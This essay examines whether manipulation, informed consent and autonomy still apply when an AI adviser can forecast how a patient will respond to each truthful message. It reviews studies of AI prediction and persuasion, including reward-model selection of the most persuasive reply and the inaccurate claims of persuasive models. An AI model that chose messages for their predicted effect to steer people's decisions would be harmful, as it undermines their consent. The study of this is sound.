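# Consent, manipulation and autonomy when an AI can predict people in detail

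## The ordinary concepts and the problem that accurate prediction poses

People use the concepts of manipulation, consent and autonomy to judge how one party may affect another's decisions. A surgeon may explain an operation to a patient but may not trick her into having it. A signature obtained by threat is not binding. An adult may reject good advice because it is her life. Philosophers, doctors and courts developed these concepts for dealings between people, who often guess wrong about how others will react. A *predictive adviser*, an AI system that can forecast how a given person would probably respond to each message it could send, does much less guessing. It is not obvious that the old distinctions still separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct for such a system.

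### The terms in everyday use

Influence is the broadest of the terms. People influence someone whenever their actions change what that person believes, wants or does, whether or not they intend it. People queuing outside a restaurant, for example, draw in passers-by without meaning to. Rational persuasion is influence by giving a person reasons and evidence that they can assess for themselves. A man who talks his friend out of buying a car by showing her its repair record has persuaded her rationally, because she can read the record and disagree with him about it.

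According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, most philosophers take coercion to mean, roughly, threatening to make a person seriously worse off than she is, or than she ought to be, if she does not agree. For example, an employer coerces a clerk by telling him to sign a false statement or lose his job. In everyday speech, the word also covers peer pressure and advertising, but the narrower sense in the encyclopedia's *Coercion* excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling.

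Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think objectionable, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. For example, a father who wants his grown-up daughter home for the holidays might sigh on the phone about the empty chair until she feels guilty enough to cancel her trip. He has not threatened her or given her any reason she didn't already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips alongside nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement). Ruling out argument and threat isn't enough to define manipulation, because the definition would still include dressing well for a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulation.

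Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary authorisation of an act they adequately understand. For example, a woman gives informed consent when she tells her dentist to pull a tooth after he has explained what an extraction and the alternative, a root canal, would involve. In medicine, a substantial intervention in a patient's body is normally impermissible without her consent, even when her doctors recommend it and it would do her good.

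Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. A nurse who declines a promotion because she would rather stay on the ward acts autonomously, even if her colleagues think she is foolish. Philosophers apply the word both to single choices and to whole lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of an addicted smoker, who may be unable to control this one habit and still count as an autonomous person in general.

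### Why doubts about manipulation spread to consent and autonomy

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King published one of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation in a 1986 book about informed consent. Manipulation is tied even more closely to autonomy, which philosophers commonly define as including freedom from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy, for example, divides self-rule into the capacity to rule oneself and the independence of one's deliberation and choice from manipulation by others. Since the 1970s, bioethicists have mostly justified requiring informed consent by appeal to autonomy.

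If we cannot tell whether a message manipulates a patient, we therefore cannot tell whether her consent was free of manipulation, or whether her choice had the independence that autonomy requires. Explanations of these concepts can also be circular. If we explain manipulation as influence that undermines autonomy, and autonomy partly as the absence of manipulation, neither explanation helps us classify a new kind of influence.

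Not everyone accepts that manipulation undermines autonomy and consent. The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulation typically leaves the target to make her own choice, and so does not take away her autonomy. She also thought much manipulation was benign or even valuable, and her main example was the cultivation of romantic love. Bioethicists have not settled how much mild manipulation is compatible with valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent treats it as an open question whether a doctor invalidates consent by putting the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis to make it sound more hopeful. So showing that an adviser manipulates a patient would not by itself show that her consent is invalid or that she has lost her autonomy.

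### A patient and three accurate messages

Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation that ten in a hundred patients do not survive. The hospital's predictive adviser can send her any of three accurate messages. It forecasts how likely she is to accept the operation after reading each one.

| Message | Wording | Forecast of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Of 100 patients who have this operation, 10 die. | 45% |
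| m₂ | Of 100 patients who have this operation, 90 survive. | 60% |
| m₃ | Of 100 patients who have this operation, 90 survive, and most of the survivors are back in their gardens within three months. | 80% |

The figures are invented, but they follow a familiar pattern. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate, though the two are equivalent. Only the framing changes between m₁ and m₂. The third message adds true information, which the adviser selects because this patient has written a great deal about her garden.

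Let P(a | m) be the probability of response a after message m. Then P(accept | m₁) = 0.45, P(accept | m₂) = 0.60 and P(accept | m₃) = 0.80, and the probabilities of refusal are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.20. Each probability is for one person and depends on the adviser's records about her, so a fuller notation would include a term for the person.

Here P(a | m) means the probability that this patient would respond with a if the adviser sent her m. In ordinary statistics, it may only record how often people who received m went on to do a. If doctors give the hopeful message mainly to patients who were already leaning towards surgery, patients who receive it will accept surgery more often even if the message has no effect on their choice. The probabilities help anyone choose between messages, and raise a question about influence, only if they describe how the patient would respond to each message.

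A forecast can be accurate without being certain. The adviser is accurate in the relevant sense if, across the occasions on which it forecasts an 80% chance of acceptance and sends the message, people accept about 80 times in 100. Our patient may well refuse after m₃. But among a hundred patients for whom the adviser makes these same three forecasts, about 45 would accept after m₁ and about 80 after m₃, so at least 35 would refuse after m₁ and accept after m₃. For those patients, the choice between two accurate messages determines whether they have the operation. An operator can therefore increase or reduce the number of operations, without lying, by setting the adviser to send m₃ or m₁.

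A human doctor also chooses her words, and an experienced surgeon probably has some idea that patients respond better to survival rates than to death rates. But her forecasts are vague. She may sense that this patient would like to hear about recovery, but she could not give one sentence a 60% chance of working and another 80%. She has few messages to choose from, often only her usual explanation, and she rarely learns what a different wording would have done. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes the corresponding advantages of an AI system, which can generate many candidate responses and select the most persuasive. The paper compares this to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech with the best predicted effect on the audience. Months may pass between a patient's visits to a human doctor, but an AI can check in as often as is most persuasive and adjust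 its messages based on all the other patients it has dealt with.

These are differences of degree, since a family doctor of thirty years might predict some patients rather well. But the degree affects which excuses people can truthfully give. A surgeon who mentions gardens out of habit can say that she had no idea it would make such a difference. The people who run the adviser cannot, because a forecast of each message's effect exists before any message is sent. Even for m₁, the least persuasive message, the forecast is that the patient will more likely than not refuse.

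### What the example puts in question

Accurate prediction may make it hard to tell persuasion from manipulation. The patient who reads m₃ receives evidence that she can check and that bears on her decision, which fits the description of rational persuasion. But the adviser chose that evidence from the available truths for its effect on her, which sounds much like manipulation. Everyday cases seldom raise this problem, because everyday manipulators tend to exaggerate, conceal something or pressure people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation allows that accurate information might manipulate merely because of how it was selected. It offers nutrition labels as a mild case, since they may lead shoppers to choose food by health rather than taste.

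Whether the patient's consent is valid is a separate question. Suppose she reads m₃, understands it and signs. She is competent, nobody has threatened her, and she believes nothing false about the operation. *The concept of voluntary consent*, a bioethics article, counts an action as voluntary if it is intentional and substantially free from controlling influences. Her signature is intentional. It is much less clear whether a message that raises her probability of accepting from 0.45 to 0.80 is a controlling influence, and the word "substantially" doesn't set a threshold. Voluntariness also comes in degrees, and the degree that valid consent requires may depend on the intervention, usually rising with its risk. The same adviser could then obtain valid consent to a blood test but not to heart surgery.

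Another question is whether a person who can be predicted this well still governs her own life. Autonomy cannot require freedom from all influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out, everything anyone does is a response to circumstances beyond their control. A theory of autonomy therefore has to separate the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do so. Prediction complicates the problem because an adviser can forecast a choice without steering it. If the adviser forecasts the patient's answer and sends her nothing, it has changed nothing, and any loss of autonomy would have to come from her predictability alone. But the adviser might also use its forecasts to decide what she reads about this operation, and later about her job, her marriage and her vote.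 Like the smoker, she could lose control of one choice and remain self-governing overall. It is harder to call her self-governing if she has made every important decision after reading a message chosen for its predicted effect on her.

The questions of whether a person consented and whether her preference was her own can have different answers. *The concept of voluntary consent* rejects authenticity as a condition of voluntary action, so on that analysis a person could act voluntarily on a preference that was not her own in the sense that matters for autonomy.

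### Three meanings of "break down"

The claim that accurate prediction makes these concepts break down could mean several things, and an argument for one does not support the others. It could mean that the concepts become hard to apply because people lack the evidence they need. There may be a fact about whether the adviser manipulated the patient, but to establish it, someone would have to see which messages the adviser considered and how it chose among them, and the patient sees only the message that arrived. Better records or outside audits would reduce this difficulty. An experiment in which people failed to notice that a system had picked a message for them would show only that the difficulty exists.

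A stronger claim is that the concepts have no determinate application, so that even someone with access to every record would find no fact about whether they apply. The closest support comes from philosophers who doubt that manipulation has sharp boundaries even among human beings. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word is tied to a list of features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and the inhibition of rational deliberation, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, placed influences on a continuum with no clear boundary between the manipulative and the rest. But Cohen's continuum has clear cases at both ends, and a vague word can still apply plainly, as "bald" does to some heads. To get from vagueness to the stronger claim, one would have to show that a predictive adviser's messages usually fall in the unclear middle. The message about gardens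 may well fall there, but one that played on the patient's terror of dying alone to get her signature would be clearly manipulative.

Someone could also hold that the concepts still apply but no longer matter. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some independent right, not because it is manipulation. If she is correct, people could agree that m₃ manipulates the patient and still have to settle the moral question of whether the adviser infringed one of the patient's rights, perhaps a right over the use of her private writing. Manipulated people could still have a complaint on Gibert's view, but it would be about the infringed right rather than the manipulation itself.

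Accurate prediction poses a similar problem for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent raises the possibility that a patient will refuse an intervention even though a highly reliable algorithm or language model predicts that patients like her will be glad to have had it. She has clearly refused, but the prediction challenges the reasons for letting her refusal decide the matter, especially the reason that patients are the best judges of their own good.

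## How well AI systems can predict and persuade people today

The hospital's adviser both predicts and persuades, but a system could do one well and the other badly. For example, a good speech may win over an audience the speaker knows nothing about. Evidence that AI systems persuade well is therefore not evidence that they predict individuals well, and researchers have mostly tested the two abilities separately.

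### Choices in psychology experiments

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by fine-tuning (further training) Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on a dataset called Psych-101. Psych-101 describes 160 experiments in ordinary language and records more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In one common type of task, a participant repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns which pays better.

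The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person went on to make, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58 (about 56%), and the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks averaged 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat plain Llama on tasks that were not in Centaur's training data, including a set of logic problems.

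Centaur makes these forecasts from a transcript of the experiment, including the participant's earlier choices. Such a transcript is very different from a hospital's records about a patient, and a run of bets on two slot machines is little help in forecasting whether someone will agree to surgery. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to the further claim that Centaur's match with human behaviour indicates some underlying match with human cognition. People who run a predictive adviser could ignore that dispute, since a forecast can be accurate even if the system behind it works nothing like a mind.

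### Forecasting one person's answers from an interview

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. In the paper's revised version, the main simulations run on Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, which reads what one person told the researchers and predicts that person's answers to questions it has not seen. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

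The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and backgrounds.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a model fine-tuned on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
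| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people don't answer consistently, and a simulation can't reasonably be expected to match an answer that the person changes two weeks later. Researchers therefore often divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 on this scale means the simulation matches someone's answers as well as that person does two weeks later. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reported 85% for an earlier version of the interview agents, and the revised figures work out to about 92%.

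These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because someone who knew nothing about the participants and always guessed the most common answer would score about 75%. The gap between the accuracy of that guess and participants' own consistency is a more informative yardstick. It is 20.2 percentage points, and a simulation given both interview and survey answers closes 13.5 of them, or about two-thirds. Knowing the individual therefore brings a real gain, but much of it requires only a small part of the interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

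The simulations were much worse at predicting choices in economic games, where people decide, for example, how much money to share or whether to trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations that used interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, so detailed knowledge of a person's life and opinions did not improve these forecasts. The players' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. Consenting to an operation is a choice with consequences, like those in the games, but it also draws on attitudes to family, religion and risk, which interviews may reveal. It isn't clear which result better indicates how well an AI could predict the patient's choice.

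The five experiments are closer to the adviser's task because they compared how people responded to different materials. The simulated effects correlated closely with the real ones (0.92) but were typically 4.9 times as large. An adviser with the same fault might pick the more effective wording but greatly overestimate the difference it would make. However, there were only five experiments, and they measured average effects across the sample.

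### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a model of one real person, usually a language model given that person's past answers. Many recent studies use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) gives the original twins' accuracy as 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the benchmark set by people answering the same questions again. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked.

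In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test. They invited the people in the dataset back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job, and put the same questions to their twins. They calculated accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the two answers divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

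The twins, which were a language model given hundreds of each person's answers, scored 0.748 for how closely their forecasts matched what people said. The same model scored 0.746 when it had only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and politics, and 0.734 when it had no information about anyone. Random answers scored 0.629. Forecasts based on hundreds of personal answers were therefore not measurably more accurate than forecasts based on the demographic facts.

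The personal answers did help to tell people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' rose from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197, which is still weak. Correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. For example, if two similar people rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4, a model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the twins' predictions put the two people in the right order.

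Changing the underlying model didn't help much. The highest average correlation from any set-up was 0.232, even though the models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT. The twins also predicted people's answers less well when different participants saw different versions of a question. This matters because a predictive adviser has to forecast how a person's answer will change with the wording.

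Park and colleagues got more encouraging results in their revised interview study, which tested whether simulations resembled the individual or only the model's generic answers. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Those based on interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. A life-story interview probably gives more clues to someone's views on religion or politics than to their reaction to an unfamiliar scenario, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The studies also used different models, data and scoring.

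A system could also use only its high-confidence predictions. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), digital twins answered survey questions for crowd workers only when the model's confidence exceeded 75%, and passed the rest to the worker. They answered about half the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. A hospital could likewise tailor messages only for the patients who are easiest to predict.

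### What makes AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing their final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

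Personalisation added very little to political persuasion, 0.43 points on average and no more than one point for any method in any of the studies. The researchers tried putting a participant's initial opinion and explanation of it into the model's instructions, fine-tuning models on personalised conversations, and using personal data to select replies. Some of these methods also used nine demographic and political details. These short profiles held much less information than a two-hour interview or years of medical records, so the result doesn't show how much a detailed profile would add.

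One of the training methods works much like the adviser. Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues implemented the speechwriting method that Burtell and Woodside had described. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's opinion. At each turn the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the participant's opinion most. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points for open-source models, but only by about 0.63 for models that commercial developers had already refined. The researchers suspect that the commercial models' replies were too similar to each other for the selection to make much difference.

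Other differences in training had larger effects. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the researchers expected from training a model with 100 times the computing power. Telling a model simply to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.34 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60. Persuasion was about 0.3 points higher for each additional checkable claim in a conversation.

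More persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. Across all the models, 81% of claims were more accurate than not, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to use information lowered its share from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be the reason the systems were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Limiting an AI adviser to accurate messages would therefore not necessarily make it much less influential.

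### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, most of whom could win up to £1,000 for persuading well. The researchers had members of the public chat by text with a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. The table shows how much each human group changed attitudes to British policy issues, relative to a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

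| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 crowd workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers who canvass for charities | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

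The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching them for another eight hours did not significantly improve their persuasiveness. Of the 275 individuals in the first two studies, none had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

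Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. One is that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular reader finds convincing. If so, sending many arguments can partly replace predicting which one will work. The hospital's adviser has to know about the patient's garden to choose m₃, but a chatbot that mentions gardens, grandchildren, travel and pain relief may persuade her without knowing which of these she cares about.

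In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers increased them by 6.6%.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. Such fading would do more to protect voters than our patient, who might sign the form and have the operation within days.

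The comparison is also a limited guide to medicine, because the participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers about policies or small donations. A doctor whom a patient has trusted for years may be more persuasive than a debating champion, and most people would think more carefully about heart surgery than about a £1 donation.

### The distance from existing systems to the imagined adviser

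AI can already persuade people better than human experts can, at least in text conversations between strangers. There is also already a system that generates many messages, forecasts their effects and sends the one with the highest forecast. The invented table in the patient's case goes beyond these abilities by giving three probabilities of acceptance for one woman. The evidence that anyone can produce such a table is weak.

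A twin that accurately predicts her opinions, such as that she values her independence, might still fail to predict whether mentioning her garden would make her more likely to accept surgery. The personalised reward model came closest to forecasting effects of this kind, but its average gain in persuasion doesn't show how accurate its forecasts were for any one person. The gains from selecting messages were also far smaller than the 35-percentage-point difference between m₁ and m₃, although points on an opinion scale are not strictly comparable with the share of patients who accept an operation.

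Such a table is also hard to check. Researchers can't compare m₁ and m₃ cleanly on the same patient, because seeing the first message could affect her response to the second. They would have to find many patients with the same three forecasts, assign each a message at random and see whether about 45%, 60% and 80% accepted. Matching rates would confirm the forecasts for the group, but not the effect of the messages on any one patient. None of the studies described here ran that test with detailed personal records and a serious decision, so the claim that an adviser could pass it is an extrapolation.

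Some of the philosophical problem arises even without such detailed forecasts. A hospital could run an ordinary experiment, find that message m₃ leads more patients to accept than m₁ does, and send m₃ to everyone. It would then be choosing among accurate messages by their average effect, without being able to tell which patients the choice had swayed.

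## Accounts of manipulation and what each says about a truthful, predictive adviser

Suppose the hospital sends the patient m₃, the message about survivors and their gardens, because that message has the highest forecast of acceptance. Everything in it is true and bears on her decision. Whether the hospital has manipulated her depends on which account of manipulation is right, and philosophers have proposed several. They developed most of these accounts with human manipulators in mind, so the intentions that matter here are those of the staff who run the adviser. Some recent definitions, such as Michael Klenk's view of manipulation as careless influence, don't require an intention to lead anyone astray.

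### Bypassing reason

One popular idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's rational deliberation. The ideal example is subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, where a film shows the words "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice and the audience then buys Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation doubts that such advertising works this way, but if it did, it would clearly be manipulation.

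Everyday manipulation rarely bypasses deliberation so completely. A daughter who cancels a trip because her father made her feel guilty has still thought about what he said. A definition that requires manipulation to bypass deliberation altogether excludes almost everything people call manipulation, while one that counts any non-rational influence includes smiling at a clerk. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, argues that the broader definition would include even ordinary speech. "Go on, do as you said" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, and listeners can tell which without assessing any evidence.

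On the strict version, the hospital doesn't manipulate the patient, because she reads a fact about recovery and weighs it. The answer is less certain on the looser version, because the sentence about gardens might inform her that people recover faster than she had feared or merely put her in a hopeful mood, and the 80% forecast doesn't show which. Message m₂ is easier to judge on the looser version, because any advantage it has over m₁ must come from its wording.

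### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. The target isn't conscious of how someone is influencing her and couldn't easily find out. The definition fits misdirection and framing effects well, since people seldom notice them. It would also explain why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy. Governing oneself may require critical reflection on one's motives, and people can't reflect on an influence they don't notice.

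Nagging and guilt trips are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening hides nothing. Radim Belohrad suggested in 2019 that manipulators hide their intentions rather than the influence itself, but the teenager's parents know what he wants. People also keep their intentions to themselves in innocent dealings, and Cohen points out that no general norm requires us to disclose them all.

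On this account, the hospital probably manipulates the patient if it sends m₃ without explanation. She sees a letter about recovery, but she doesn't know that the adviser compared it with two other messages, or that it mentions gardens because she has written so much about hers, and she has no easy way to find out. It is less clear how much the hospital would have to tell her. If it added a note that software had tailored the letter, she would know about the selection, but not that the sentence about gardens had raised her forecast from 60% to 80%.

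Under a related condition that Alan Strudler proposed in 2005, influence is manipulative if it has the desired effect only because the person is unaware of the events that produce it. If a patient would accept the operation even after seeing all three forecasts, the hospital's influence on her wouldn't meet that condition. But Strudler presented it as a sufficient condition rather than a full definition, so the hospital could still be manipulating her in another way.

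### Trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the way the target falls short is typically against her own interest. Shakespeare's Iago is the classic example, since he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

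A person can manipulate someone without saying anything false. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Defining Manipulation*, describes selling a house to a naive buyer by stressing that it has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. Cohen gives an example that depends only on the order of the facts. Someone wants his listener to be furious with a colleague, so he accurately reports a blunder but waits several sentences before naming the person responsible. The listener immediately suspects the colleague, and he is still somewhat angry after he learns that someone else was to blame.

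The patient has no false belief either, so under the trickery account, whether the message manipulates her depends on her attention and emotions. If it makes her think so much about her garden that she barely considers a one-in-ten chance of dying, she is paying too little attention to the risk. But if gardening is the main thing she hopes the operation will let her do again, she may be giving the garden the attention it deserves. The forecast doesn't show which case is hers, because she might accept the operation in either.

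Philosophers also disagree about whose standard determines whether influence is manipulative. On Noggle's 1996 view, it depends on whether the influencer regards the resulting mental state as faulty, while Jason Hanna argued in 2015 that the state must actually be faulty. Suppose the staff believe that patients worry too much about death rates. On Noggle's view, they wouldn't be manipulating the patient by drawing her attention away from the risk, even if they were wrong about how much she should worry.

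The trickery account has trouble explaining why nagging and peer pressure count as manipulation, since neither needs to give anyone a faulty belief or emotion. Cohen also argues that a manipulator can succeed without making the target fall short in any way. He imagines a beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop and only then asks the father for money. A minute earlier, the father would have walked past. Now his hand is in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates look frivolous beside the beggar's need. When he gives, he is acting on values he really holds.

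The beggar resembles the adviser because he predicts when an honest request will work and waits for that moment. Cohen considers this manipulation, although some readers may see only good timing. Cohen accepts that people will disagree about some of his examples.

### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who has made it clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best, but agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor. In their 1986 book, they classed such cases as manipulation because the doctor applies more pressure than a persuader does and less than a coercer. This account explains nagging and emotional blackmail much better than the trickery account does.

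Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way. A waiter who lists the most profitable dish first, for example, puts no pressure on anyone. The amount of pressure is also a poor guide to the kind of influence. Cohen compares a gang member who demands your shoes under threat of a beating with a rich man who offers a million dollars for them. The million may be harder to resist, but only the gang member coerces you. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) objects that manipulation is hard to define as whatever lies between persuasion and coercion, because people dispute what those two are. It places messages tailored to individuals in the grey area between them, along with tendentious political messages that contain nothing false.

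The patient is under no pressure from m₃, since she can ignore the letter without upsetting anyone. The hospital is therefore not manipulating her through pressure, though it may be manipulating her in another way. The adviser might also predict that an accurate reminder every evening would make her even more likely to accept. If the hospital sent those reminders, it would be nagging her, even though the reminders were true.

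### Interference with responses to reasons

Moti Gorin argues that people can manipulate someone with good arguments. In his example, Jacques believes in God and thinks life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them and kills himself. James has manipulated Jacques without bypassing or impairing his reasoning.

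In 2018 Gorin described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. According to Cohen, he counts deliberate, non-coercive influence as manipulation if it meets one of these conditions:

- The influencer believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do what the influencer wants.
- The influencer believes that the target has sufficient reason, but is not motivated by it.
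- The target's sufficient reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless leads the target to act for some other reason.
- The influencer uses a method that doesn't reliably track reasons.

The verdict on m₃ therefore depends partly on why the staff want the patient to accept. If they are trying to fill operating theatres, they meet the second condition even if surgery is right for her. If they want her to live longer but mention gardens because doing so will get her to sign, they arguably meet the third. They meet neither condition if they recommend surgery because it would let her garden again, and tell her so.

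Suppose two patients love gardening equally, but only one has good reason to have the operation. An adviser whose method is to rank accurate messages by forecast acceptance alone could send m₃ to both. It would respond to what moves each woman, whether or not she has reason to accept, so it plausibly meets the fourth condition. On Gorin's definition, the hospital therefore probably manipulates the patient, even if the staff have good motives.

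The fourth condition has its own counterexample. A friendly pat on the shoulder can encourage a colleague without tracking any reasons, and hardly anyone would call it manipulation. Cohen adds that Gorin's conditions don't show when an ulterior motive matters. In one example, David truthfully tells Dina that a party would be good for her career, while privately hoping she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen thinks this is manipulation if David raises the subject himself, knowing that Dina is interested in him, but not if she asked him whether to go. Similarly, m₃ would seem more innocent if the patient had asked how soon she could get back to her garden.

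Massimo Renzo's 2025 account requires a more specific intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulators in his sense interfere with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, intending her either to fail to do what she has reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. Staff who send m₃ to help the patient see what recovery would mean for her don't fit this description. They would fit it if they hoped that thinking about her garden would stop her asking about the risks. Staff who want more acceptances and don't care how well patients reason are harder to classify, since they may not intend anyone to fail in either way.

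There are different kinds of reasons, which is a difficulty for both accounts. The patient's longing for her garden may be a strong reason by her own standards, while a surgeon thinking only of medical benefit might give it little weight. Until a theory specifies which reasons a manipulator has to interfere with, people could know exactly what the staff intended and still disagree about whether it was manipulation.

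### Inducing mistakes

Some manipulation looks like trickery and some looks like pressure, so a few philosophers define manipulation as influence that involves either one. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) argues that definitions that list alternatives are also hard to use, because avoiding one item on the list may conflict with avoiding another. For example, being open about an influence could conflict with preventing harm.

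In a 2025 book, Noggle proposed that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads the victim to adopt a faulty mental state, while pressure leads the victim to act akratically, or against their own better judgement. A parent who knows he shouldn't buy the phone but gives in for the sake of a quiet evening makes the second kind of mistake.

Noggle had developed the idea in earlier papers, and Cohen's objections to those papers would also apply to a theory on which manipulation requires a mistake. One objection uses an example from Barnhill. While you and your partner are disagreeing about a camping trip, your partner calls out to the children to ask whether they want to go. They cheer, and you correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them. Your partner has manipulated you, but you made no mistake in giving in.

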